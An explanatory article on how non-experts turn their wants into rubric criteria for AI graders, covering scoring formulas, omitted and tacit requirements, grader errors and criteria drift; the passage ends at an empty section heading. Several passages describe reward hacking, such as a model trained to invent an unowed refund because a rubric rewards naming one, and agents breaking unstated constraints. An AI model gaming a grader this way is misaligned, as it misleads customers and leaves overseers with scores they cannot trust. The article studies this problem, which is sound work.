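# How non-experts turn what they want into written criteria for AI graders

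## How a written criterion becomes a score and then a target

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers use them to judge what language models produce, with a second language model doing the marking. Rubrics suit work that has no single right answer, such as a reply to an angry customer, which a program cannot check the way it can check a sum or test code. Earlier methods asked a model for one overall mark, or trained a scoring model on large numbers of human choices between pairs of outputs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how separate lines of research on evaluation, training and safety all moved toward explicit criteria, partly because a single number did little to explain why an output had succeeded or failed.

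A shop or clinic that uses an AI system can write its own criteria for good output and give them to a grader, the language model that decides which criteria an output meets. The person or organization that does this is the deployer, who usually has no training in AI or measurement.

The deployer wants something, for example that customers who complain come away satisfied and correctly informed. Part of that wish becomes written criteria, each a statement that an output can satisfy or fail. The grader checks an output against each criterion and returns a verdict, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The score becomes a target under optimization, which is any process that selects or trains for a higher score. Optimization can be as simple as picking the best-scoring of ten drafts, or it can be reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's internal parameters to make high-scoring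 outputs more likely. If the criteria are misspecified, meaning they reward something other than what their author wants, optimization still selects or trains for what they reward.

### Products that take the deployer's text

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a beta feature for agents built on its Claude models. The deployer describes a task and must supply a plain-text rubric. The agent produces a first version, and a grader checks it against each criterion independently, in a separate context window so that the agent's choices do not influence the verdict. If the work fails any criterion, the agent receives the grader's explanation and revises. This repeats until the work satisfies the rubric or reaches the limit on rounds, which is three by default and twenty at most. The criteria shape the output without changing the model. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example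 of Spiral, a writing tool from the company Every, which scores each draft against Every's editorial principles and the user's own voice and shows the user only the drafts that pass.

Amazon's cloud service Bedrock also trains the model on the scores. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* lists an option called "Model as Judge", in which the deployer chooses a grader model, writes its instructions, and defines the evaluation criteria and scoring guidelines. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the model in training then generates several responses to each prompt, the grader scores them, and Bedrock uses the scores to train the model. AWS's launch post, *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, presents the service as one for "everyday developers" without deep expertise in machine learning. These developers still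 build software, so a shop owner would probably need one, or a contractor, to use the service.

The same kind of text can also be used only for testing. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* shows how to set up a grader without code by writing instructions in natural language and defining labels that each count as a pass or a fail. Its example is a human resources assistant that must not speculate about promotions or disciplinary action. The grader's verdicts go into a report for the team, so a bad criterion does harm only if the team then reworks the assistant until the report looks good. OpenAI offered graders for both testing and training, but its *Deprecations* gives November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform.

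### The score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard form of the score. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, positive if it describes something the author wants in an output and negative if it describes something unwanted. The grader returns *g*ₖ = 1 when the criterion holds for the output and 0 when it does not. Then

score = ( Σ⁺ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ⁻ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ) ) / Σ |*w*ₖ|

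where Σ⁺ runs over the positive weights, Σ⁻ over the negative ones, and the sum below the line over all of them. In words, an output earns the weight of every wanted property it has and the size of the weight of every unwanted property it avoids, and the total is then divided by everything it could have earned. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a shop owner wants to score replies to complaints and writes three criteria: the reply apologizes (weight 2), it tells the customer what refund they will get (weight 3), and it offers a next step (weight 3). A customer complains about a kettle bought three years ago, and the shop's terms don't allow a refund. One reply apologizes and offers a repair. Another apologizes, promises a forty-dollar refund, and explains how to claim it.

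| Criterion | Weight | Honest reply | Reply with an invented refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologizes | 2 | met | met |
| Tells the customer what refund they will get | 3 | not met | met |
| Offers a next step | 3 | met | met |
| Score | | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The grader's verdicts follow from the text and the arithmetic is right, but any process that selects for the score will favor the reply with the false promise. Adding a negative criterion helps only if it penalizes that fault. If the owner adds "blames the customer" with weight −2, both replies avoid it and the scores become 7/10 and 10/10, so the order stays the same. A large enough penalty for invented refunds could reverse it.

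Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weighting. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give that reason for an earlier and simpler version, in which all weights are positive and the rubric writer phrases a fault as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"). They also tried a variant without the formula, in which the grader saw all the criteria with their importance labels and gave one overall rating. Models trained on this rating did best overall in their tests on medical and scientific questions. The fixed weighted sum was easier to interpret, but they found it could be brittle.

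The sample rubric for Anthropic's feature has no weights, and the feature returns a result such as "satisfied" or "needs revision". If its grader required a reply to meet all of the shop owner's criteria, it would send the honest reply back for revision until the reply included a refund.

### Three sources of error

The perfect score for a false promise can have more than one cause, and the causes call for different repairs.

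The owner's wish may be incomplete. Perhaps the owner pictured only customers who were owed money and had no view about the others. Careful wording cannot help until the owner decides what they want for those other customers.

A criterion can also fall short when the owner knows what they want but the text doesn't fully express it. The owner knows that nobody may promise money the shop does not owe, but left this out because it seemed obvious. Loose wording can cause the same problem. If an honest reply says the customer will get no refund, one grader could accept that as telling the customer "what refund they will get" and another could reject it. Anthropic warns deployers that vague criteria such as "The data looks good" produce noisy results, yet its own sample rubric for a financial model asks for growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable" and leaves the grader to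 decide what is reasonable.

When a rubric leaves something out, an outsider often cannot tell from the rubric alone whether the user wanted it but didn't write it down, or hadn't thought about it. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with an invented spreadsheet task. A user asks for a column of totals, and the rubric checks that the column exists and that the sums are right. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the finished numbers, which won't update when someone edits the data. Both get full marks. The user may have forgotten to mention live formulas or may never have thought about them. Asking the user would help to settle this, although people also change their minds about what they want once they see outputs.

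The remaining source of error is the grader, which can misread a clear text. A reply that says "we will look into a refund for you" names no refund, but a lenient grader may give credit for it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders make such errors in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They took criteria that people had written for research reports and coding agents, removed the ambiguous and uncheckable ones (about 6%), and had human annotators label 2,458 output-criterion pairs. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages a grader's accuracy on criteria the output meets and on criteria it fails. The highest model scores were 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding agents, while human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels. The best graders of spring 2026 therefore read clear criteria about as well as trained people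 did, and newer models have since replaced them.

Cheaper graders make more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five graders with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical and scientific answers, and all five wrongly gave credit more often than they wrongly withheld it. GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its scientific ones, and wrongly withheld it in 6.8% and 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, wrongly gave credit in about 5% of its verdicts.

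A grader can also fail because it lacks information it needs. When Hasanbeig and colleagues gave their grader spreadsheets with the computed values filled in, its verdicts changed about half as often between repeated gradings, and it made a third fewer wrong passes. Similarly, in the shop, a criterion that demands the correct refund is useless if the grader cannot look up the order.

Not all researchers divide the problem this way. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish grader failure from limits in the rubric's design, which groups the incomplete wish with the inexact text. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from political science that runs from a background concept (everything a word like "helpful" might mean) to a systematized concept (the one meaning chosen for the purpose), then to indicators and scores. It treats the grader as the indicator, so it barely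 separates the wording of a criterion from the grader's reading of it, and its checklist starts from the systematized concept, omitting the background concept. For a deployer without training, the early steps deserve at least as much attention as the late ones. A better grader fixes only misreadings, so even a flawless one would still give the invented refund 8/8 under the shop owner's rubric.

### Why short criteria appeal, and why they weigh more than instructions

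The main attraction is that three sentences take a few minutes to write, while training a scoring model on human preferences takes a large number of comparisons. The sentences are also readable. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists interpretability and control among the main motives for the method: people can see which criterion lowered an output's score, and they can choose which qualities earn marks. An owner who decides that apologies matter less can change a 2 to a 1 and leave everything else alone.

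Criteria also help the grader. Gunjal and colleagues asked models of various sizes to score pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately made worse. Every model identified the better answer more reliably with a rubric written for the question than without one, and the smallest models improved most. But strong models had drafted those rubrics from reference answers, one for each question. When the same researchers trained a model on a short generic list for all questions, it did worse than models trained on question-specific rubrics, because the list missed what particular questions required. The shop owner's rubric is between these two kinds. It fits the business, but the same list applies to every complaint, including those the owner did not anticipate.

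Setting up a panel of human raters forces people to spell out what they are measuring and for whom. Chehbouni and colleagues worry that cheap automated graders remove this useful friction, because people can type a criterion into a text box without working out either.

Leaving things out of an ordinary instruction often does little harm, because the model fills in some of what is missing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how much. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travelers and describing products), wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and checked the outputs for the rest. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional ones, which apply only in some situations. The shop owner's missing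 rule, to promise a refund only when one is due, is conditional. When a new version of the model was released, the rate at which it met a requirement was almost twice as likely to drop sharply if the requirement was unstated. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. The stronger ones filled in more, so current models probably fill in more still.

Optimization works against this help. The shop owner's rubric gives no points for honesty about refunds, and an honest reply loses three points out of eight whenever no refund is due. A model that would never have invented a refund just because an instruction told it to now gets a higher score each time it invents one. Hasanbeig and colleagues make the general point that "once a rubric becomes a reward its defects become the policy's target", where the policy is the model in training. Training usually penalizes the model for moving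 away from its original version, as in the standard objective that Shan and Shao set out, so old habits do not vanish at once. The same penalty also limits the improvements the deployer hoped for.

The score doesn't reveal a faulty criterion, because that criterion helps produce it. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to the product that OpenAI is retiring, recommends comparing the grader's marks with those of human experts, because a model that has learned to exploit its grader will get high marks from the grader and low marks from the experts. For replies to a shop's customers, the expert is the shop owner, who would have to read some of the replies.

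## Wants that never get written down

The shop owner's rubric had no criterion for refunds that the shop does not owe, so it was faulty regardless of how its criteria were worded or weighted. This is an omission, meaning something the author cares about that no criterion mentions. The most direct evidence on how much people leave out comes from research on personal and business decisions that predates AI graders.

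### Listing one's own objectives

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students about important decisions of their own. Each student first wrote down every relevant objective, meaning anything they wanted from the decision, such as a convenient location or a better salary. They then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked all that applied, and matched the items on their handwritten list to the ticked ones. Ticked items with a match counted as self-generated, and the rest counted as recognized, because the student had acknowledged them only after seeing them in print. Finally, the students ranked or rated the importance of the ticked items. One broad handwritten objective could match several items on the master list, so writing in general terms did not automatically lower a student's count of self-generated objectives.

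In Study 1, full-time MBA students imagined that they were choosing an MBA program, a choice they had all made in real life. The 62 who completed the forms correctly wrote down an average of 7.4 objectives and later ticked an average of 13.6 on a list. Of those 13.6, they had written down 6.0 themselves and only recognized the other 7.6. The students left out important objectives too, with 71% omitting at least one of the five they ranked highest.

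Being in a hurry doesn't seem to explain why the students left items out. If it did, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognized the most new items afterwards, but the data showed no such pattern. In Study 3, the participants were looking for summer internships and had a week to think about their objectives, but they still missed more than half of them. The researchers had told them to return to the question several times, encouraged them to consult other people and sent a reminder partway through.

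| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA program, already chosen | MBA program, already chosen | Summer internship, still open |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognized | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | no ranking |
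| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |

The same paper describes a business case from 1995, when the disk-drive maker Seagate was merging about a dozen software firms it had bought. One of the researchers interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on what the new company should achieve, including questions about particular groups such as customers and shareholders. The executives then received their own lists in writing and could add to them. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them (36%), and only one had named more than half. This is weaker evidence than the studies with students, because the executives approved the combined list as a group and did not tick items individually, so the 36% assumes that every executive wanted all 39.

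### Whether the master list plants wants

A master list might suggest wants that people didn't already have. A student may tick "alumni support" because it sounds sensible, despite never having cared about it. The number of recognized objectives would then partly measure how readily people agree with suggestions.

Several facts count against this. The students were anonymous, so they had little reason to tick items just to look thorough, and they left about half of each list unticked. In Study 2 they ranked their ten most important objectives a week after the first session, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Recognized objectives had an average rank of 5.8 in the top ten, and self-generated ones had an average rank of 5.1.

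In Study 3, the students also rated the importance of two comparison items from 1 to 9. Mentoring other employees, a bogus objective that was not on the master list and that no student had mentioned, averaged 2.9. Improving communication skills, which was on the list but which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7. Recognized objectives averaged 6.8 and self-generated ones 7.4.

The ratings show that the students did not call everything important, but not that they already held the recognized objectives before reading the list. Most students had passed over the communication item, and none had seen the bogus one while ticking, so both were likely to get low ratings anyway. A stricter test would put a plausible but irrelevant objective on the master list and count how many people ticked it. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because Bond and colleagues accepted every match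 that the students made, including some doubtful ones. One student, for example, matched an enjoyable environment to making good networking contacts. Stricter matching would have left even fewer self-generated objectives.

Whether a want is old or new matters less to someone writing a rubric. If the shop owner reads "does not promise money we don't owe" on a list and replies "of course not", the criterion belongs in the rubric, even if the owner had never put the thought into words. As a rough estimate of how much a rubric can miss, if the students in Study 3 had used their ratings as weights, the objectives they failed to list would have carried about half of the total weight. A rubric made from their own lists could have given full marks to an internship that met none of those missing objectives.

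Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. A student who forgets to list pleasant colleagues may still notice unpleasant ones at the interview, whereas a grader has only the rubric and the output. The researchers attributed the gaps to an overly narrow mental picture of the decision, and in 2010 they followed up on this explanation and possible remedies. It is uncertain how large the gap would be for deployers. The students knew their subject well and wrote about their own lives, while a deployer has to anticipate requests from strangers, which is probably harder. But a rubric for complaint replies has a narrower scope than the choice of a school.

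### Knowledge that seems too obvious to mention

Software developers met a similar problem long before language models. In requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a piece of software should do, an analyst interviews a customer and turns the answers into requirements. Tacit knowledge is what the customer knows but does not pass on. *Unknown Knowns* (2011) distinguishes four reasons for this, and all of them could apply to the shop owner:

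- The owner keeps something back on purpose, such as a wish that replies should discourage refund claims.
- The owner doesn't realize that a fact is useful, for example that the shop's terms changed last year.
- The owner tries to describe the tone that calms an angry regular customer but cannot find the words.
- The owner checks the purchase date before answering any complaint and is no longer aware of doing so.

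Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, studied how unstated knowledge comes out. One of them played the analyst in 34 simulated interviews with software engineers and with experts in fields such as medicine and public administration, who all brought ideas for new software. An art historian wanted a system to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that photo libraries held many of the relevant pictures only on paper, but he did not mention this because he did not think it mattered. It came up because the analyst happened to ask which file format the pictures were in.

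The researchers use an existing framework that sorts relevant information by who has it and who knows about it. If the analyst suspects that the customer knows something, such as how an office currently monitors its projects, the analyst can ask. The paper photographs were an "unknown known": the customer knew about them, but the analyst did not know to ask. In an interview about a smart elevator, neither person thought of safety certification, which made it an "unknown unknown". Asking the customer would not have been enough, and someone would have had to consult the regulations or another expert.

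A master list can remind people of common goals, but no general list would include the state of one art historian's photo archive. Criteria often depend on local facts like this one or a shop's refund terms.

Misunderstandings were useful in the interviews. Ferrari and colleagues collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found unclear or had misread, and by their count over 90% of these led to something the customer had left unsaid or that neither person had known. They classified the remarks themselves and present the figures as an illustration, not a test. A misreading did not help when the analyst failed to notice it, because then nobody asked a question. Similarly, a grader that returns only a verdict can apply a plausible but wrong reading of a criterion, and the person who wrote the criterion will not find out without checking the verdicts.

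Some knowledge does not come out in conversation. *Knowns and unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) combined nine interviews with more than 80 hours of observing maritime surveyors and concluded that the observation uncovered essential information. The nearest equivalent for a shop would be to watch how experienced staff answer complaints.

### How models and graders fill the gap

A model has to answer even when the request leaves out what a good answer depends on. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. Three models all classified 1,881 of them, just over half, as needing more context. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked "Is coffee good for you?" may praise antioxidants, which is poor advice for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers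 also found signs that default answers fit people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies better than others, although human and model evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately on this. A default answer that suits one shop's customers can therefore be wrong for another's.

Evaluators also fill gaps in what they are told, sometimes by relying on surface qualities such as style. When Malaviya and colleagues gave them details about the person asking, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among models and by 3 to 5 among people. The evaluators also cited surface qualities less often to justify their choices.

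Graders can still apply their own standards when a criterion is written down. Among the grading errors that Peng and colleagues collected, one grader replaced the explicit criterion with a general norm, giving credit for an answer in English because the user had written in English. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer did not call the filter necessary. Such additions might occasionally match what the criterion's author forgot to write, but the author has no control over them.

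Rubric writers can also leave out which criteria matter more. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, and the other is short and recommends a single option. Each meets two of the four criteria, so which answer is better depends on weights that the rubric does not supply. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol 400 such conflicts with no rule for resolving them, it chose a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of cases. A formula with fixed weights avoids the problem because the rubric writer has to choose the weights, whereas a grader that gives one overall rating has to weigh the criteria itself.

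### Harmless and harmful omissions

Nobody can write down everything they want, but many omissions are harmless. Leaving a requirement out of an ordinary instruction does no damage if the model reliably meets it anyway, which Yang and colleagues found is far more common for format requirements than for conditional ones.

The same study suggests that people tend to write down requirements that models often meet without being told, and leave out those that models miss. Of its 60 requirements, 21 came from prompts that developers had published. Models met these by default in 65.2% of cases, compared with 21.5% for requirements found by analysing faulty outputs. Only three of the 21 were conditional, so the developers had rarely covered special cases, where the model most needed instructions. These were professional prompts, and Yang and colleagues did not observe anyone writing them, so non-experts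 may write differently.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, turned the distinction into a test. They took complete tasks for AI agents, deleted one or two details, ran agents on the shortened version several times and compared the end states. They called a deletion:

- benign, if agents succeeded and every run ended in the same state;
- divergent, if some runs succeeded but the runs ended in different states;
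- outcome-critical, if no run succeeded;
- a new task, if every run ended in the same wrong state because the shortened text described a different but valid job.

Cutting the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34, for example, changes the task. An agent can carry out the shortened request perfectly and still return users of the wrong age.

The researchers made 233 shortened versions of a set of simulated office tasks. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The proportions do not show how often omissions do harm in everyday use, because the method favored removing details that a model had judged important and hard to guess. The test also requires a way to recognize success, which the researchers had because they started from complete tasks. A deployer who has forgotten a want has no complete version to compare with.

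The harm from leaving information out is easier to see for some kinds of information than for others. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks and ran five recent models on them. They checked separately whether an agent finished the task and whether it followed the constraints in the full version, such as which files it was allowed to open.

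| Information missing from the request | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When an agent isn't told the goal, it usually fails to deliver, and the user notices. Leaving out the constraints doesn't make it deliver less often, and the finished work may not show what went wrong. The agents also seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were missing. The 4.7% comes from a harsh setting, in which the researchers supplied tools that broke the constraints and didn't instruct the agents to avoid them. In ordinary work, breaking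 a constraint is often less convenient.

Agents do somewhat better when they can discover an unstated requirement by examining their surroundings. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios of this type, covering issues such as privacy, accessibility and the risk of catastrophic mistakes. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them in early 2026. Newer models may pass more, but a deployer still cannot assume that a model will infer an unstated requirement from its surroundings.

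Omissions from a rubric need to be judged more strictly than omissions from an instruction. An omission from a rubric is harmless only if the model behaves well by default and no other criterion rewards it for behaving badly. The shop owner can probably leave out "reply in the customer's language", because models do so anyway and no criterion rewards using a different language. Leaving out the rule about refunds is not harmless, because another criterion rewards naming a refund.

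Writing down every conceivable want can make a model miss a larger share of them. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when each stood alone in a prompt, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, and a grader that checks each criterion separately avoids much of the problem, although the author still has to think of the criteria.

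### How many outputs it takes to notice

In practice, people often discover an omission when they read an output and dislike it. Yang and colleagues calculated how much reading this takes. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the unstated requirement applies, *v* the share of those in which the output violates it, and *d* the chance that the reader notices a violation. To find the omission with probability *p*, the reader has to inspect

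*N* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *rvd*)

outputs, provided that the cases are independent. A requirement that applies to 20% of cases, fails in half of them and is always noticed takes 29 outputs to find with 95% probability.

The shop owner could easily need to read more replies. Suppose that one complaint in ten comes from a customer who is owed nothing, and that the model invents a refund in half of these cases. An invented refund looks like good service unless the owner checks the purchase date, so suppose the owner catches half of them. The owner would then have to read 119 replies for a 95% chance of noticing the problem. The formula also assumes that the owner's idea of a good reply doesn't change along the way.

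## Criteria that change while outputs are being judged

A shop owner who reads 119 replies to find one missing rule may finish with a different idea of a good reply. By the thirtieth identical apology, the owner may have decided that apologies sound insincere, after accepting the first 29. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. The researchers observed this in nine people trying out EvalGen, a tool that helps users build automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

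### Building checks with EvalGen

EvalGen starts from a prompt and a batch of a model's outputs for that prompt. The user can let GPT-4 suggest criteria, write them by hand, or grade at least five outputs before choosing any criteria. The user can edit, delete and add criteria, and decides whether code or a grader should check each one.

GPT-4 then writes one or more candidate checks for each criterion. A check on length might be a few lines of code that count words, while a check on tone would be an instruction to a grader. While EvalGen generates and runs the candidates, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and can explain what is wrong with the bad ones. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate check that fails an approved output drops in the ranking. When the user stops grading, EvalGen keeps, for each criterion, the candidate that best matches the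 grades, and a report card shows how well the whole set matches them.

The report card gives two measures. Coverage, *C*, is the share of outputs the user considers bad that the checks also fail. The false failure rate, *F*, is the share of outputs the user considers good that the checks wrongly fail. EvalGen combines them as

alignment = 2*C*(1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*)

which is the harmonic mean of *C* and 1 − *F*, and is low whenever either of those is low. One failed check is enough to fail an output. An extra check therefore never lowers coverage, but it never lowers the false failure rate either.

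Both measures use the user's grades as the correct answers. Suppose the shop owner grades 20 replies and calls 8 of them bad, and the checks fail 6 of the bad replies and 3 of the 12 good ones. Coverage is 75% and the false failure rate is 25%. The owner then notices that two approved replies, which had also passed every check, promised refunds that the shop did not owe. Once the owner changes those two grades, coverage falls to 60% and the false failure rate rises to 30%, although the checks have not changed.

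Before studying users, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates its criteria without asking the user. The comparison used two tasks, which were to extract facts from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal information and to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the outputs, and two of the researchers graded all of them.

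| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Graded outputs supplied to the system | 16 | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Checks in the final set | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48.3% | 48.3% | 66.5% | 54.4% |

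On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught more bad outputs than SPADE with fewer than half as many checks. One of SPADE's checks was code that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen had a grader decide whether the description was positive throughout. On the medical task the systems tied, each missing two-thirds of the bad outputs. The false failure rates match because the researchers set the same limit for both systems. The limit was 10% for the medical task and 40% for the products, where SPADE had found no workable set of checks at 10%.

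The researchers also chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, so the comparison shows what the tool can do for someone who already knows which outputs are bad. But the people in the user study were often unsure which outputs were bad.

### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

The participants were the first nine people who answered a Twitter post and had experience building products on language models. They were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. The researchers gave each participant a prompt and up to 40 minutes to build checks for it. The prompt was an instruction for GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, out of a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

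In a study by Shankar and colleagues, seven participants chose criteria before they graded anything. One of them later said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first. The two who began by grading found this very useful, and one of them discovered rules while grading that were not in the prompt.

As they graded, five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another became unsure what the rule about hashtags should be after noticing that some outputs copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" while others wrote "Nike". This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

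Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades, which made the grades a less accurate record of that person's opinion. Participants' ratings of how well the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

Criteria drift covers several kinds of change. Someone who adds a rule after seeing a new fault has found an omission, while the participant who had to think about "Nike" faced a question that had not come up before. The two participants who moved from all proper nouns to most instead relaxed a standard they had already stated and applied. Some cases also look like wording problems. Two participants received the same check for hashtags, which searched outputs for the # character. It worked for the one who wanted "Nike" without the symbol, but not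 for the one who wanted no entities from hashtags at all. Shankar and colleagues say that the second participant's case can also count as drift, because that participant could refine the criterion only after grading several outputs.

"Who Validates the Validators?" concludes that it is impossible to settle criteria completely before judging outputs. A study of nine people is too small to establish that, and the participants were working on someone else's prompt, for someone else's purpose. A shop owner knows more about complaints than they knew about the tweets they were given, and so might settle more criteria in advance. But the participants had experience with language models, and a deployer without it would probably foresee fewer of the ways in which outputs go wrong. The study also used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made many obvious mistakes, each of which could prompt a new criterion. Current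 models probably make fewer, but someone would still have to decide whether "Nike" is acceptable even if the model made no mistakes.

### Later studies

Research from 2025 and 2026 has built on the finding more than retested it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, takes criteria drift as its starting point and derives criteria from outputs. It adds that, for scoring, the discovered criteria must also separate one score level from the next and account for every input.

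*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team that asked domain experts to review the criteria for a chatbot. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, mainly by clarifying the questions that the grader had to answer. They also disagreed with some of the grader's scores when they compared them with the chatbot's outputs. This extends the evidence from developers to domain experts, although the clearer questions may reflect better wording more than a change in what the experts wanted.

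More practice at judging outputs does not necessarily produce better criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. Their judgments shifted between rounds, and they merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references.

The most careful measurement comes from Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. In two sessions a median of 23 days apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in their own fields. Each session included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the participants did not know it would be. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01).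 Individual ratings were much less steady, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect repetition. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently call it a real change. Yet they detected no change in the relative importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

Some apparent drift may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. The study could not detect new criteria, because everyone rated the same eight qualities. The quality of the ideas a participant had just read did not predict how they rated the repeated idea, though ideas from the first session could still have shifted their standards in the second.

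Zhang and colleagues also fitted an AI evaluator to the first session's ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's rating, though the correction is uncertain because that change was uncertain. Still, a deployer who tunes a system to grades from a single session also risks mistaking a shift in ratings for an improvement.

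### Why a list made in advance falls short

Teachers who grade with rubrics have the same difficulty. Sadler (2009) argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that criteria fixed beforehand cannot fully capture the quality of complex student work such as essays and designs. He based this on conversations with academics and on reasoning about how criteria work, not on an experiment.

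Teachers form an impression of the whole work while they notice particular features, and that impression sometimes conflicts with the criteria. A teacher may find an essay brilliant without scoring it highly on every criterion, or find it mediocre even though it scores well on all of them. Sometimes the teacher can name the quality missing from the list, which Sadler calls an "emergent" criterion, but cannot openly use it because the published list amounts to a promise to the students. Teachers commonly respond by adjusting the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves.

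Sadler gives several reasons why lists of criteria fall short. Any list is a sample from a larger pool. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection compiled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some qualities are hard or impossible to put into words. Even a written criterion gets part of its meaning from the works the teacher applies it to, much as the rule about hashtags became definite only when "Nike" appeared.

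Qualities can also matter in combination, and even six criteria form 15 pairs. In the shop, a cheerful tone is welcome and a refusal may be correct, but a cheerful refusal can sound like mockery. Sadler doubts that longer lists would help, because breaking quality into more parts makes it harder to combine them into an overall judgment.

He proposes a demanding test for a set of criteria. Someone tries to find or invent outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, and poor work that is strong on all of them. The set is sufficient only if both attempts fail. The shop owner's rubric does not pass, because the reply with the invented refund meets every criterion but is still bad. The owner can see this by judging the reply as a whole, as teachers do when they correct a total that looks wrong. A grader that checks criteria one at a time has no overall impression to compare with the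 total.

Sadler acknowledges that overall impressions have faults too. After several excellent essays, a teacher may mark an average one too harshly, and many teachers gradually become more lenient or severe as they work through a large pile. The same effects could lead someone to revise a criterion halfway through a batch of outputs.

### When giving reasons changes the preference

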